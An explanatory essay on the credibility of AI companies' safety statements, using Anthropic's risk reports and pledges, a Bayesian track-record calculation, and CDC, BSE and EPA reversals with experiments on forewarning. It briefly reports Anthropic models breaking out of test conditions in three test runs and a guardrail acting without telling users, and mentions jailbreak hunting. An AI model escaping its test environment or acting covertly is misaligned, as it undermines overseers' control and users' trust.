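# How AI companies' safety statements gain and lose credibility

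## Safety statements and what makes them believable

A safety statement is anything an AI company says in public about the risks of its models or how it will handle them. Companies that build advanced models regularly make such statements, describing how dangerous the models are, what they have tested and what they will do if the danger grows. Outsiders can seldom repeat a company's tests, so it matters a lot whether they believe what the company says. Companies also sometimes revise their statements.

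In its February 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, rated the risk that its models would help someone make known types of chemical or biological weapons as "very low but not negligible". In August it retroactively raised this rating to "low". The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* explains why. Anthropic runs automatic filters that block answers useful for building such weapons, but from May 2025 to April 2026 these filters did not run on the platforms where outside contractors chat with the models to produce training feedback. Roughly 50,000 people had access to these platforms, and a setting meant for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging. Anthropic searched the old transcripts and found no clearly concerning misuse, but wrote that the discovery pointed to "an increased likelihood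 of other, similar issues unknown to us".

This was a reversal, meaning a later statement that contradicts or withdraws an earlier one by the same speaker. The August report also contained a change that only looks like a reversal. Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment (models acting on aims their makers did not intend) in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The new rating covers a later date and later models, so the February rating for misalignment may have been right when Anthropic gave it.

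### Four kinds of statement

A rating like the one Anthropic corrected is a claim about what present models can do, how they behave and how much risk they pose. Companies also make forecasts, pledges and non-binding goals, and these go wrong in different ways.

A claim about a present model can be false on the day the company makes it, usually because the company missed something. It can also be true only because of where the company set a threshold. Anthropic's framework used to set its threshold for novel weapons at AI that can "significantly help" people trying to build them. By August 2026 the threshold covered only AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. According to The Next Web, Anthropic reported that its models may give such people significant uplift but do not meet the new threshold. A reader who saw only the statement about the threshold would get the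 wrong idea. Outsiders can also accept one claim about a model and doubt another. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and assesses their risks, reviewed Anthropic's account of models automating research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

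Forecasts are statements about what models will do or when. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes one from Anthropic's prospectus, the document a company files before it sells shares to the public. Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold at which AI-assisted research doubles the pace of AI progress. On 10 November 2026 it amended the filing to say it had determined that the threshold was met, based on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. The day before, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, it had written that it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner thinks both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the company's research. That seems right, and it means the amended filing's determination is partly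 a forecast, though it is worded as a present fact.

A forecast that something "may imminently" happen can hardly be proven wrong, because "may" allows either outcome and "imminently" gives no date. This wording protects the forecaster, but the audience cannot judge the forecast's accuracy afterwards.

In a pledge, a company says what it will do. Meta clearly pledges in its safety framework that if a model reaches the critical risk threshold and the company cannot mitigate the danger, "we will stop development". METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found conditions for halting development in eight of twelve companies' frameworks. Companies break some pledges outright. Google, for example, released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model without the safety documentation it had apparently promised to governments. Fortune (2025) reported that a spokesperson called the model card "forthcoming"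 on 2 April and that Google still had not published one a week later.

Other pledges fail before they are tested, because the company rewrites them. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that reviewers for the AI Safety Index, a set of grades from the Future of Life Institute, judged that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or eliminated earlier commitments to pause. Withdrawing a pledge is not obviously worse than keeping one the company won't follow. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the research institute GovAI favored honesty about constraints over commitments that a company will not follow in practice. If a company leaves a pledge on its website after it stops intending to keep it, the pledge misleads people even if the company never has occasion to break it.

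Non-binding goals are aims that a company says it is working towards but may change. In February 2026 Anthropic set itself the goal of finding jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty combined. The bounty rewards people for finding jailbreaks. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* gives a target date of 1 January 2027 and the company's "moderate confidence" of success. Anthropic reports that it finished on 6 October 2026. Missing the date would not have broken a promise. The company can also drop or soften a goal, and its archive page has a section for goals it has "meaningfully modified". A less visible weakness is that the company assesses its own success, in this case through a report comparing its own findings with the bounty's.

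### Where companies make them, and who reads them

AI companies make their most formal safety statements in three kinds of document. A system card, which some companies call a model card, comes out with a new model and reports its tests and safeguards. A safety framework is a standing policy on which dangerous abilities the company tests for and which safeguards those abilities require. Anthropic published its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023 and has rewritten it several times. Risk reports are newer and broader than system cards. They cover all of a company's models, including those that only its staff use, and the security and safeguards around them. Anthropic expects to publish one every three to six months. In a June 2026 policy proposal, Anthropic (2026) argued that every developer should publish all three documents to give "governments, evaluators,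 and the public" a record of what models can do and how the developer manages the risk.

Companies also make safety statements in less formal settings. Spokespeople answer reporters, as Google's did about the missing model card. Chief executives give interviews, testify before legislatures and write essays. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the size of AI's risks depends heavily on the choices of the people who build it. Such an essay may reach far more people than a system card while providing much less evidence.

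Few members of the public will read the formal documents. Anthropic's system card for its model Fable 5 ran to 319 pages, and its August risk report to 186. Specialists read them and pass on what they find. In June 2026, they found that the Fable 5 card described a guardrail that acted without notifying the user. Fortune (2026) describes the backlash from AI researchers and other users, which led the company to improve its transparency. So even a disclosure that few people read can reach a large audience within days through experts' criticism of it.

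California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, so officials can hold a company to a policy that would otherwise be voluntary. Legislators also question companies directly. After Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken out of test conditions, US congressman Greg Casar led a demand for information, and the company replied in writing on 24 August 2026. In a follow-up letter on his office's website, Casar listed questions that he said the company had not fully answered, including whether it could now affirm that the three incidents it had found in 141,006 test runs were the only ones.

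Investors read the prospectus. Business customers want something they can show to others. Vinh Nguyen reports in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Building Trust in AI Is Critical to the Frontier's Future* that executives at the council's meetings wanted assurances that would build confidence among their boards, regulators and clients. Employees are also unusually well-placed readers because they can compare the framework with what happens at work. Anthropic (2026) describes, on the page that logs changes to the RSP, channels through which staff can report possible violations or ask about them informally.

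Rival companies look for precedents in each other's safety statements. Anthropic says it discloses its failures partly so that other developers will check for the same gaps. GovAI worries about the opposite effect, that competitors will use Anthropic's looser RSP as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Each audience can also read documents written for the others. Zinner compared a filing for investors with a card for technical readers, and any journalist can do the same.

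### Credibility, trust and compliance

Credibility is how far an audience believes a speaker's statements, given how competent, honest and biased it thinks the speaker is. Competence here means that the company is in a position to know whether its statements are true. The missing filters bear on competence, because Anthropic says it had not considered that risk could arise on its feedback platforms.

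An honest safety statement reports what the company knows. Before publishing the August report, Anthropic gave an instance of its model Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked it to look for misstatements and omissions in the draft section on misalignment. In its review, which Anthropic published, the model called the section candid and largely faithful but said one part was "more reassuring than the full record supports", a problem outsiders could not have detected from the section alone.

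A sincere speaker can still be biased. A company that makes its money from AI, for example, will tend to find reasons to keep building it. Anthropic concluded in both risk reports that its continued development of AI passes a cost-benefit test. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) said of this conclusion, "Obviously they cannot be objective about this," though he was not accusing anyone of lying.

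Credibility depends on what the audience perceives, so an honest and competent company can lack it, and a smooth one can have more than it deserves. Credibility can also vary from one sentence to the next. Mowshowitz believed Anthropic's accounts of its own failures and was grateful for them, but he did not believe its summary of the risk. He thought calling the risk "very low" would be misleading at best and was himself inclined towards "medium".

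General trust is broader than belief in a particular statement. It is an attitude to the whole company or industry, and it extends to matters on which the company has said nothing. Nguyen describes public mistrust as at an all-time high, but a person who shares that mistrust may still believe a particular statement, especially one that embarrasses the company making it. Compliance, which means doing what the speaker asks, is also different from belief. A hospital may believe a developer's warning that a model makes mistakes and still use it unsupervised because it is short of staff. Another may obey every usage rule because it fears losing its contract, while thinking the reasons for the rules are nonsense. Surveys of trust and counts of people following the rules therefore measure credibility only indirectly.

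### Cheap talk

Economists call a statement cheap talk when making it has no direct consequences for the speaker and binds nobody. Cheap talk can still be informative when the speaker and listener want the same thing, because the speaker has no reason to mislead and the listener can believe what is said. It becomes less reliable when their interests diverge. A company with a dangerous model can write "risk is very low" as easily as a company with a safe one, and if both have reason to write it, the phrase does not help anyone tell them apart.

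Much of what AI companies publish about safety starts out as voluntary statements. Anthropic (2026), for example, calls its Responsible Scaling Policy a "voluntary framework". Such statements carry weight when the company has a good track record, when it gives something up by making them, or when somebody might check them.

To build a track record, a company needs to make statements that can later be checked against events. The jailbreak goal is useful because it had a date and a stated confidence, and anyone can see that the company reported success about three months early. Risk ratings are much harder to score. Mowshowitz points out that no strict definition seems to separate "very low" from "low" or "medium", and a year without catastrophe is about what one would expect under any of the three.

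A statement can be informative as soon as it is made if the company loses something by making it or acting on it. Axios reported that in August 2026 OpenAI was slowing the release of its next model, Astra, because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. A delay means lost sales and gives competitors time. A company that privately thought its model was harmless would have less reason to accept that, so the delay supports the stated worry in a way that a press release could not. However, a display of caution can also be good advertising. Admissions hurt a company too. Anthropic's admission about the unfiltered contractor chats revealed something no outsider would have found by reading its website.

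A false statement is risky if someone might check it, even if nobody does. For its November 2026 review, METR saw a private version of the risk report and other non-public data. Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could tell readers whether its findings depended significantly on anything redacted. Nguyen reports that in September, Anthropic and OpenAI committed to giving outside evaluators the same access as employees and letting them publish without the companies' editorial control. But he also reports that in many cases AI companies have paid the same reviewers for testing services and lured away their staff with better pay.

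Outsiders still cannot check many safety claims. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* notes that some headline results depend on Anthropic's internal testing frameworks, or on configurations unavailable through its public interfaces, and that similar practices are common across the industry. Sometimes a check is available but goes unused. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with a say in how Anthropic is run, has had the power to request an external review of the company's risk reports, but it did not request one for the August report.

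### How much one failure costs

A small calculation with invented numbers shows why a track record is slow to build and quick to damage. Suppose a speaker is either careful or careless. A careful speaker's confident claims turn out true 95% of the time, and a careless speaker's 70% of the time. The audience cannot tell which kind of speaker it is dealing with and starts with a 50% belief that the speaker is careful.

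Bayes' rule can be used to update the belief that a speaker is careful. The new odds are the old odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the speaker is careful divided by its probability if the speaker is careless. If a careful speaker's confident claims fail 5% of the time and a careless speaker's fail 30% of the time, one failed claim has a likelihood ratio of 0.05 / 0.30, or 1/6. Odds of 1 to 1 then become 1 to 6, and belief that the speaker is careful falls from 50% to 1/7, or about 14%.

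A success moves belief the other way, but only slightly, because careless speakers are usually right too. Each success multiplies the odds in the speaker's favor by 0.95 / 0.70, or about 1.36. Starting from odds of 1/6, the speaker needs six successes to get just past even.

Suppose instead that the speaker says "probably" rather than "certainly", and that these weaker claims come true 80% of the time for careful speakers and 60% of the time for careless ones. A failure now multiplies the odds that the speaker is careful by 0.20 / 0.40, or 1/2, and belief drops only to 33%. Each success multiplies the odds by 0.80 / 0.60, or about 1.33, so three successes more than offset the failure.

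| Successes since the failure | Belief that the speaker is careful, confident claims | Belief that the speaker is careful, hedged claims |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14% | 33% |
| 1 | 18% | 40% |
| 2 | 23% | 47% |
| 3 | 29% | 54% |
| 4 | 36% | 61% |
| 5 | 43% | 68% |
| 6 | 51% | 74% |

A company should not hedge everything. Hedging softens each failure, but a careful speaker who hedges also takes longer to show that it is careful. In this example, the audience again starts at even odds that the speaker is careful. If a careful speaker makes twenty confident claims and nineteen come true, as its 95% rate would suggest, the audience ends up about 98% sure that it is careful. If it makes twenty hedged claims and sixteen come true, the audience ends up about 86% sure. The audience needs the wording to match how sure the speaker is, which is the idea behind calibration.

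The model assumes that the audience knows the success rates for each type of speaker, and that every claim eventually proves true or false in public. It leaves out bias. A speaker's errors might all lean towards reassurance, and an audience that noticed the pattern would trust the speaker less than a count of errors suggests. The model also leaves out the stakes, so a wrong release date counts as much as a wrong statement about biological weapons. Finally, it treats claims as independent, although one failure can cast doubt on many other claims, as Anthropic inferred about itself when it found the missing filters.

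The model's largest omission may be that the speaker often decides which failures the audience hears about. In the model, a failure always counts against the speaker. But an admitted error can be evidence of care, because a careful company may look for its mistakes and publish them while a careless one never finds its own. Mowshowitz thought slightly better of Anthropic after reading the August report and its long list of embarrassing lapses, provided the company had not left out the worst of them.

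## Public agencies that reversed their advice

Public agencies, like AI companies, make claims about risk that few outsiders can check. The agencies have a longer record of reversals, and pollsters have followed some of them closely. The best-documented case is the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which changed its COVID-19 advice several times in 2020 and 2021. Trust in the CDC fell over the same period.

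An agency may change its advice because the evidence changed. Sometimes the old advice served an unstated aim, such as saving masks for hospitals. In other cases the agency gave an assurance that went beyond its evidence, and events later contradicted it. A reversal can have more than one of these causes, and the public may suspect one that the agency denies.

### Masks in spring 2020

On 27 February 2020 the CDC wrote on Facebook that only health workers treating COVID-19 patients, people sick with the disease and some of those caring for them needed masks. On 3 April it recommended cloth masks for everyone in public places where it was hard to keep a distance. Between the two statements, researchers had found that people without symptoms could spread the virus, so the CDC had new evidence for the change.

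Many people who read the April announcement did not accept that explanation. *COVID-19 and Masking Disparities* (Laurent-Simpson, 2023) analyzed 1,042 Facebook posts, made up of the announcement and the replies beneath it. About 7% of the posts accused the CDC of lying. A former surgical nurse wrote that the government had not wanted civilians to buy up the N95 masks (close-fitting masks that filter out fine particles) that hospitals needed. The suspicion had some basis, because in late February the US Surgeon General had tweeted both that masks did not protect the general public and that health workers would be at risk without them. Officials had therefore mentioned the shortage, but a reader could fairly wonder whether it had influenced what they said about effectiveness.

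Much of the anger came from people who agreed with the new advice. Some had worn masks all along and took the reversal as proof that the CDC had been incompetent or dishonest in February. Others had followed the February advice and now felt that it had put them in danger. An agency that corrects itself can therefore lose credibility even with people who think the correction is right. The percentages are weak evidence of how common each complaint was among the public, because people who reply to an agency's Facebook post are not a representative sample.

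People acted on the new advice despite distrust. *Mask-Wearing Increased After a Government Recommendation* (2020) used a national survey of 3,933 adults that happened to be under way when the CDC announced the advice. Reported mask-wearing was flat from 3 to 4 April, while the news was still spreading. With adjustment for differences between the two groups of respondents, it rose from 49% on those two days to 61% on 5–7 April. This increase was larger than the change in 18 of the 22 other precautions in the survey. Among people who strongly trusted infectious disease experts, mask-wearing rose by 17 percentage points.

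The later group had only 448 people, and 84% of them were people of color, compared with 29% of the earlier group. The adjustment reduced the rise from 21 points to 12, so the difference in who answered accounted for much of the original rise and could explain some of what remained. Still, Google searches for face masks peaked on 4 April while searches for hand washing did not, and it seems likely that the announcement changed behavior.

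Trust in the CDC fell that spring even as compliance with its mask advice rose. The share of adults with high confidence in the agency dropped from 82% in early February 2020 to 68% in early May, according to *Change in confidence in public health entities among US adults between 2020–2024* (Melchinger, Omer and colleagues, 2025).

### Masks and isolation in 2021

On 13 May 2021 the CDC announced that fully vaccinated people could go without masks in most indoor places. On 27 July it advised them to wear masks indoors again wherever the virus was spreading quickly, because vaccinated people who caught the new Delta variant could pass it on. In December it changed its advice on isolation. *Enhancing Trust in Public Health*, from the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health and funded by the CDC, tracks the share of adults who trusted each level of government "a great deal" for accurate information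 about the outbreak.

| Poll dates | 2021 reversals since the previous poll | CDC | State health department | Local health department |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2–9 February 2021 | | 59% | 43% | 41% |
| 25 March–6 April 2021 | None | 52% | 39% | 38% |
| 11–21 June 2021 | Masks off for vaccinated people (May) | 48% | 37% | 35% |
| 14–26 July 2021 | None | 46% | 35% | 34% |
| 1–22 February 2022 | Masks back on (July), shorter isolation (December) | 42% | 31% | 34% |

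The fourth poll ended on 26 July, the day before the reversal. By the next poll, the CDC had also changed its isolation advice, so nobody can tell how much each change contributed to the four-point fall.

The CDC changed its isolation advice on 27 December 2021. *The CDC is under fire for its new quarantine guidelines* (Thier, 2021) reported that infected people would isolate for five days instead of ten if they met conditions such as no longer having symptoms. The CDC did not require a negative test. It published its reasons about a week later, according to MPR News' *CDC posts rationale for shorter isolation, quarantine* (2022).

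The Omicron variant was then leaving hospitals, schools and businesses short of staff. William Petri, a professor of medicine at the University of Virginia, recounts that some critics suspected the CDC wanted to get people back to work and that science was secondary. In an online survey of 603 adults on 5 and 6 January 2022, 44% said they now thought it more likely that economic factors influenced the CDC's guidance, and 26% said the change had lowered their overall trust in its recommendations. Only a quarter correctly applied the new rules to all four hypothetical cases they were given. The respondents came from a pool of paid survey-takers, and they had to recall what they had thought before the announcement, which people do badly.

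The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Confidence Declines in CDC and Dr. Anthony Fauci* (2022) does not rely on respondents' recall because its pollsters questioned the same panel repeatedly. Confidence that the CDC was giving trustworthy information about COVID-19 fell modestly, from 77% in November 2021 to 72% in mid-January 2022. Galvin's *Half of Adults Are in Favor of Shortened COVID-19 Isolation Period* (2022) reported that 53% of adults backed the shorter isolation period, but people can support a decision and still think less of how an agency reached it.

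People's explanations for the CDC's changes to its COVID-19 advice depended heavily on how much they already trusted health officials. The Harvard Opinion Research Program's *Enhancing Trust in Public Health* reports a survey of 2,821 adults, conducted with the Association of State and Territorial Health Officials between 31 March and 12 April 2022. People with the most trust in their state health agency believed that science had driven the changes. Most of those who trusted it "somewhat" thought that politics and business had also played a part, and those with the least trust thought that politics and business were the main reasons. The survey also found that trust had recovered slightly since February, after declining the previous year.

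### British beef and New York's air

In the late 1980s and early 1990s, a fatal brain disease, bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), spread through British cattle. The government repeatedly told the public that beef was safe, relying at first on the theory that BSE would behave like scrapie, a sheep disease not known to infect people. On 20 March 1996, the government announced that BSE had probably spread to humans.

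The *Executive Summary of the Report of the Inquiry* (2000), from the public BSE Inquiry led by Lord Phillips, found that the government had not hidden the growing evidence against the scrapie theory but had never told the public that human infection now looked more likely. Some government statements also failed to explain that beef was safe only if farmers and slaughterhouses observed certain precautions. Most people heard that beef was safe without hearing those conditions.

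The inquiry did not think that ministers had deliberately lied. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Britain Minimized 'Mad Cow' Illness, Report Says*, they wanted to prevent consumer panic and protect beef exports. Many officials recognized the risk in theory but felt "in their heart of hearts" that it would never happen, according to a passage from the inquiry quoted by The Independent. The inquiry also found that advisory committees had repeatedly toned down their assessments to avoid alarming people. Such bias is harder to catch than lying because the speakers believe what they say.

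On 18 September 2001, a week after the attacks on the World Trade Center, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) announced that the air in New York was safe to breathe. Almost two years later, *EPA's Response to the World Trade Center Collapse* (2003), a report by the agency's internal watchdog, the Inspector General, found that the EPA "did not have sufficient data and analyses" for the announcement (quoted in Lawrence Journal-World, *White House urged EPA to give rosy air reports*). The agency had not yet adequately monitored several pollutants, including soot and dioxin.

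The Inspector General also found that a White House council had persuaded the EPA to add reassuring statements to its press releases and delete cautionary ones. According to the Center for Public Integrity, samples contained two to three times the EPA's danger limit for asbestos, but the council changed the wording to "slightly above" the limit. The president's senior environmental adviser defended the White House's involvement on grounds of national security. Despite these findings, a Senate committee later concluded in its own report that neither the EPA nor the White House had acted inappropriately. According to the Center for Effective Government's *Committee Report Finds No EPA Fault After 9/11* (2003), the committee's Republican chairman had dismissed a request for a hearing as "strictly political".

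### Which kind of reversal did most harm

The beef case is the best evidence that excessive assurance damages trust. The BSE inquiry, as quoted by the later British Infected Blood Inquiry, judged that the impression that BSE could not pass to humans was "a significant factor" in the public's feeling of betrayal. It also concluded that the disease had damaged confidence in what the government said about risk. The inquiry was careful, but it had no series of polls like the CDC's to measure the loss. The news was also terrible enough that people would have been frightened and angry in March 1996 even if ministers had spoken more cautiously beforehand, and the inquiry could not observe how much angrier the assurances made them.

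*Trust In US Federal, State, And Local Public Health Agencies During COVID-19* (SteelFisher, Findling and colleagues, 2023) gives more direct evidence of why people trust or distrust the CDC. It surveyed 4,208 adults in February 2022 and asked those with less than "a great deal" of trust in an agency for their major reasons. For the CDC, 74% chose political influence, 73% too many conflicting recommendations and 60% private-sector influence, while only 35% chose its failure to do enough to stop the virus. Among people who trusted the CDC a great deal, 94% gave its use of valid research as a major reason, and only 49% gave its success in controlling the spread.

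These answers suggest that people forgive poor results more readily than motives they distrust. But respondents chose their reasons from a list, and may have chosen them to justify feelings they already had. Someone who dislikes the CDC for other reasons can easily agree that it is too political.

A change of advice may do little harm by itself, and the harm may come when experts seem to contradict one another. In *Conflict among experts in health recommendations and corresponding public trust*, Mainous, Sharma and colleagues (2024) analyzed a 2022 national survey of 5,842 US adults that covered both. Among people who thought that expert recommendations often conflict, 61% had high trust in government health agencies as a source of information, compared with 82% of people who saw little conflict. The odds of high trust were nearly three times as great for people who saw little conflict, and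 the ratio was still 2.86 after the researchers controlled for perceived change, age, sex, race, education, income and trust in social media.

Perceived change had a weaker link with trust. In the paper's table, 68% of people who thought recommendations often change had high trust, against 76% of those who did not. (The abstract gives 65% and 82%, which do not match the table.) The link disappeared once the researchers controlled for perceived conflict. The odds ratio was then 0.95 (95% confidence interval 0.62 to 1.46), where 1 means no link.

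An agency that honestly revises its advice may still suffer real harm, even though the weak link looks encouraging. Someone who remembers the CDC's two statements on masks might describe them as a change or as a contradiction. If changes in advice are one reason people see conflict, then controlling for perceived conflict removes part of the harm those changes did from the result.

From these cases, I think an agency loses the least credibility when it reverses its advice because the evidence changed, provided that people believe this is the reason. It loses more when it had unstated aims or gave too much assurance, and these two causes are hard to rank because they tend to occur together. British officials overstated the safety of beef partly to protect exports, and the White House edited the EPA's statements to be more reassuring for reasons that New Yorkers did not hear at the time. Once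 people learn of such a motive, they have reason to doubt the speaker's other reassurances too.

### Whether the reversals caused the decline

Trust in the CDC fell while the agency was changing its advice, but other events in those years may also have contributed. In the Harvard series, the largest drop between consecutive polls, from 59% to 52%, came before the CDC's first 2021 change to its mask advice. Between February 2021 and February 2022, state health departments lost about the same proportion of their strongest supporters as the CDC did (28% and 29%), although the CDC had made the announcements. Many states followed the CDC's advice and may have shared the blame, but a general loss of trust in health officials would produce the same pattern.

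The Annenberg panel provides similar evidence. Among Republicans and people who lean Republican, confidence in the CDC fell by 12 points between November 2021 and January 2022. Confidence in the Food and Drug Administration, which had not issued the isolation advice, fell by 9 points in the same group. If confidence in the CDC would have fallen by 9 points anyway, the isolation change explains only about 3 of the 12 points. But some respondents may have blamed every federal health agency for the CDC's decision, in which case the effect was larger.

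Deaths, lockdowns and partisan attacks could all have contributed to a broader decline in trust. The Annenberg Public Policy Center noted that conservative media had that January accused the CDC of lying about COVID-19 deaths, based partly on a deceptively edited video of its director. Trust in American institutions had also been falling since long before the pandemic, according to *Trust in Medicine, the Health System & Public Health*, Blendon and Benson's (2022) review of more than forty years of polls.

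The largest recorded fall in trust in the CDC came later, and the most obvious explanation is politics. *One Year In* (2026), by the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health and the de Beaumont Foundation, reports that the share of adults who trusted the agency's health recommendations at least somewhat stayed between 74% and 78% from February 2022 to spring 2025. By spring 2026, a year into the new administration's leadership of the agency, it was 50%. Trust fell from 92% to 34% among Democrats and rose from 63% to 67% among Republicans. Gillian SteelFisher, who directs Harvard's polling program, told PBS that trust in public health institutions had never fallen so far so quickly.

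The CDC's advice also changed in this period, most visibly when the administration revised the childhood vaccine schedule in January 2026. But a change of advice alone probably wouldn't move trust among Republicans and Democrats in opposite directions. In the Harvard poll, 68% of adults agreed that leaders' personal beliefs had too much influence on federal health recommendations. The wording of the question also affects the results. When KFF (2026), a health policy research organization, asked in January about trust in the CDC for vaccine information, 43% of Republicans and 55% of Democrats said they trusted it.

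The survey that Mainous and colleagues analyzed cannot separate these influences either. Each person answered it only once, so it cannot show whether perceived conflict came before or after distrust. Distrust could plausibly have come first, since in the Harvard and ASTHO results, people who already distrusted health officials were quicker to see politics behind a change. Mainous and colleagues also did not control for political party, which could affect both how much conflict people notice and how far they trust the government. And the trust question was about cancer information, and people may judge agencies differently on cancer than on masks.

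These records support only a rough estimate. A single reversal by the CDC probably lowered trust in the agency by a few points, and a change in its leadership lowered trust far more. To measure the effect of a reversal by itself, researchers have to choose at random who hears about one.

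## Experiments on reversals and on forewarning

When researchers randomly assign people to read about a reversal or not, large groups will be similar in politics, age and existing trust, so a later difference between them most likely comes from what they read. This is harder with real reversals. By the time researchers ran such experiments on COVID-19 advice, nearly everyone had lived through the changes, so there was no unexposed comparison group, and researchers could only remind some participants of the changes.

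### Reminders that advice has changed

Rafkin, Shreekumar and Vautrey's *When guidance changes* (2021) reports an online experiment with about 1,900 Americans in early April 2020, around the time the CDC changed its advice on masks. All participants saw the CDC's latest projection of coronavirus deaths, and a randomly chosen group also read how President Trump had earlier played down the threat. Participants estimated the death toll themselves and could earn money for accuracy, which gave them a reason to report what they believed. Those who had read about Trump's earlier statements were less likely to revise their estimates in response to the projection, and they reported lower trust in the government.

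These results fit a model in which listeners treat each official statement as a noisy signal and decide how much weight to give it. In the simplest version of such a model,

new estimate = (1 − w) × old estimate + w × official projection,

where w lies between 0 and 1 and is larger for a source that the listener considers reliable. Take someone who expects 40,000 deaths and hears a projection of 100,000 (both numbers are invented). With a w of 0.6 the new estimate is 76,000, and with a w of 0.4 it is only 64,000. An earlier statement that now looks wrong lowers w, and the listener learns less from the next one even if it is accurate.

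Trump had changed his position, but the projection came from the CDC. Doubt about him apparently spread to another part of the same government.

However, the experiment may not isolate the effect of inconsistency. According to *A brief forewarning intervention overcomes negative effects of salient changes in COVID-19 guidance* (Gretton, Meyers and colleagues, 2021), the comparison group read neutral statements such as "The novel coronavirus has affected American life." Both groups then read statements in which Trump acknowledged the risk. The reminded group had therefore read about both a change of position and a president dismissing a danger that people could by then see for themselves. They may have rated him lower for being wrong, and might have done so even if he had never changed his mind. Rafkin and colleagues acknowledged this problem. Many Americans also had strong feelings about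 Trump, so a less divisive speaker might have got a different reaction.

Gretton and colleagues made their two versions much more alike and used "public health officials" and "scientists" as the speakers. For their first study, in October 2020, they recruited 190 people in Canada and 110 in the United States through Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each person read four short passages about COVID-19 that presented the advice and findings as either constant or changed. In the constant version, officials had advised people "months ago" to wear masks and still did, while in the changed version they had advised against masks "months ago" and now recommended them. Both versions were defensible in the United States, depending on whether "months ago" meant February or April.

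People who read the changed version rated health authorities' expertise 0.47 points lower on a seven-point scale, and scientists' expertise 0.44 points lower. They also rated scientists' trustworthiness 0.36 points lower and health authorities' trustworthiness 0.31 points lower, though the difference for health authorities' trustworthiness was just short of statistical significance.

The effect on people's intentions was less consistent. Among Canadians, the intention to download a contact-tracing app fell from 3.16 to 2.41 on a five-point scale, while among Americans it hardly changed. The two groups differed in more than nationality. The Canadians were asked about a specific government app, and some of them had met stricter entry requirements for the study. Intentions to get vaccinated did not change in either country, but more than 80% of participants already said they probably or definitely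 would, which left little room for an effect.

The study had no neutral group that read nothing about constancy or change, so the gap between the versions could mean that stressing change damages trust, that stressing constancy builds it, or both.

### A forewarning of 98 words

Forewarning means telling an audience in advance that advice may change, and why. Gretton and colleagues tested it in their second study, with 1,399 Americans recruited in November and December 2020. The researchers first gave some participants a 98-word message, presented as a reading-comprehension task. In it, they explained that scientists may find better evidence later, so knowledge is "evolving and improving." They then asked readers to imagine being a public health authority, and pointed out that an official who always follows the best available science will end up changing the recommendations. After that, participants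 read either the constant or the changed version of the advice, as in the first study.

| Average rating | Constant advice, no forewarning | Changed advice, no forewarning | Constant advice, forewarning | Changed advice, forewarning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthiness of health authorities (1–7) | 5.17 | 4.80 | 4.98 | 5.08 |
| Expertise of health authorities (1–7) | 5.30 | 4.91 | 5.01 | 5.09 |
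| Intention to get a COVID-19 vaccine (1–5) | 3.81 | 3.62 | 3.79 | 3.87 |

Without the forewarning, stressing change lowered trustworthiness ratings by 0.37 points, a small effect of about a quarter of a standard deviation. With the forewarning, the two versions did not differ significantly on any of the three measures.

Forewarning raised ratings of authorities whose advice had changed, but it also lowered ratings of those whose advice had stayed the same. With forewarning, trustworthiness ratings were 0.28 points higher when people read about changed advice and 0.19 lower when they read about constant advice, though the decrease could be due to chance. Expertise ratings were only 0.18 points higher for changed advice, which could also be due to chance, and 0.29 lower for constant advice, which probably was not. The gap in expertise ratings narrowed mostly because forewarned people gave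 lower ratings to authorities whose advice had been constant.

Gretton and colleagues suggest that a speaker may benefit from presenting change positively only when the advice is in fact changing. But an official who forewarns people usually doesn't know whether the advice will change. Based on the averages in the table, forewarning gains 0.28 points of trustworthiness when advice changes and loses 0.19 when it does not, so it raises trustworthiness on average when the chance of a change is above 0.19 / (0.28 + 0.19), or about 40%. For expertise, the threshold is about 62%. Both thresholds are imprecise because the estimated gains and losses are imprecise. The loss may also be smaller outside the experiment, where few people get a reminder that advice has stayed the same.

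There are other reasons for caution. The researchers combined two separately registered studies, which they had not planned to do. Using regression, they estimated that trustworthiness rose by 0.31 points after changed advice, with a standard error of 0.12, so the true gain could plausibly be below 0.1 or above 0.5. The result for vaccination was exploratory, and it fell just short of statistical significance when the researchers controlled for other differences between participants.

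It is also unclear why the message worked. Forewarned people found changes in health recommendations slightly more acceptable (5.89 versus 5.70), but they did not view changes in the science more positively. The message set expectations, presented change positively and invited sympathy for officials, and the study could not separate the effects of these three elements.

### Explanations that made little difference

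*Policy Revisions During Crisis* (Hartmann, Humphreys and colleagues, 2024) reports a much larger experiment, with 10,500 citizens in Germany. It also found that inconsistent advice lowered the perceived credibility and competence of the government. Some participants read about the scientific process and how normal it is for recommendations to change, which had a positive but not statistically significant effect.

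This can still be consistent with the American result. If the true benefit of forewarning is near the bottom of the range in Gretton and colleagues' study, even an experiment with 10,500 people could fail to detect it once they were divided into groups. But the German result makes a large benefit less likely.

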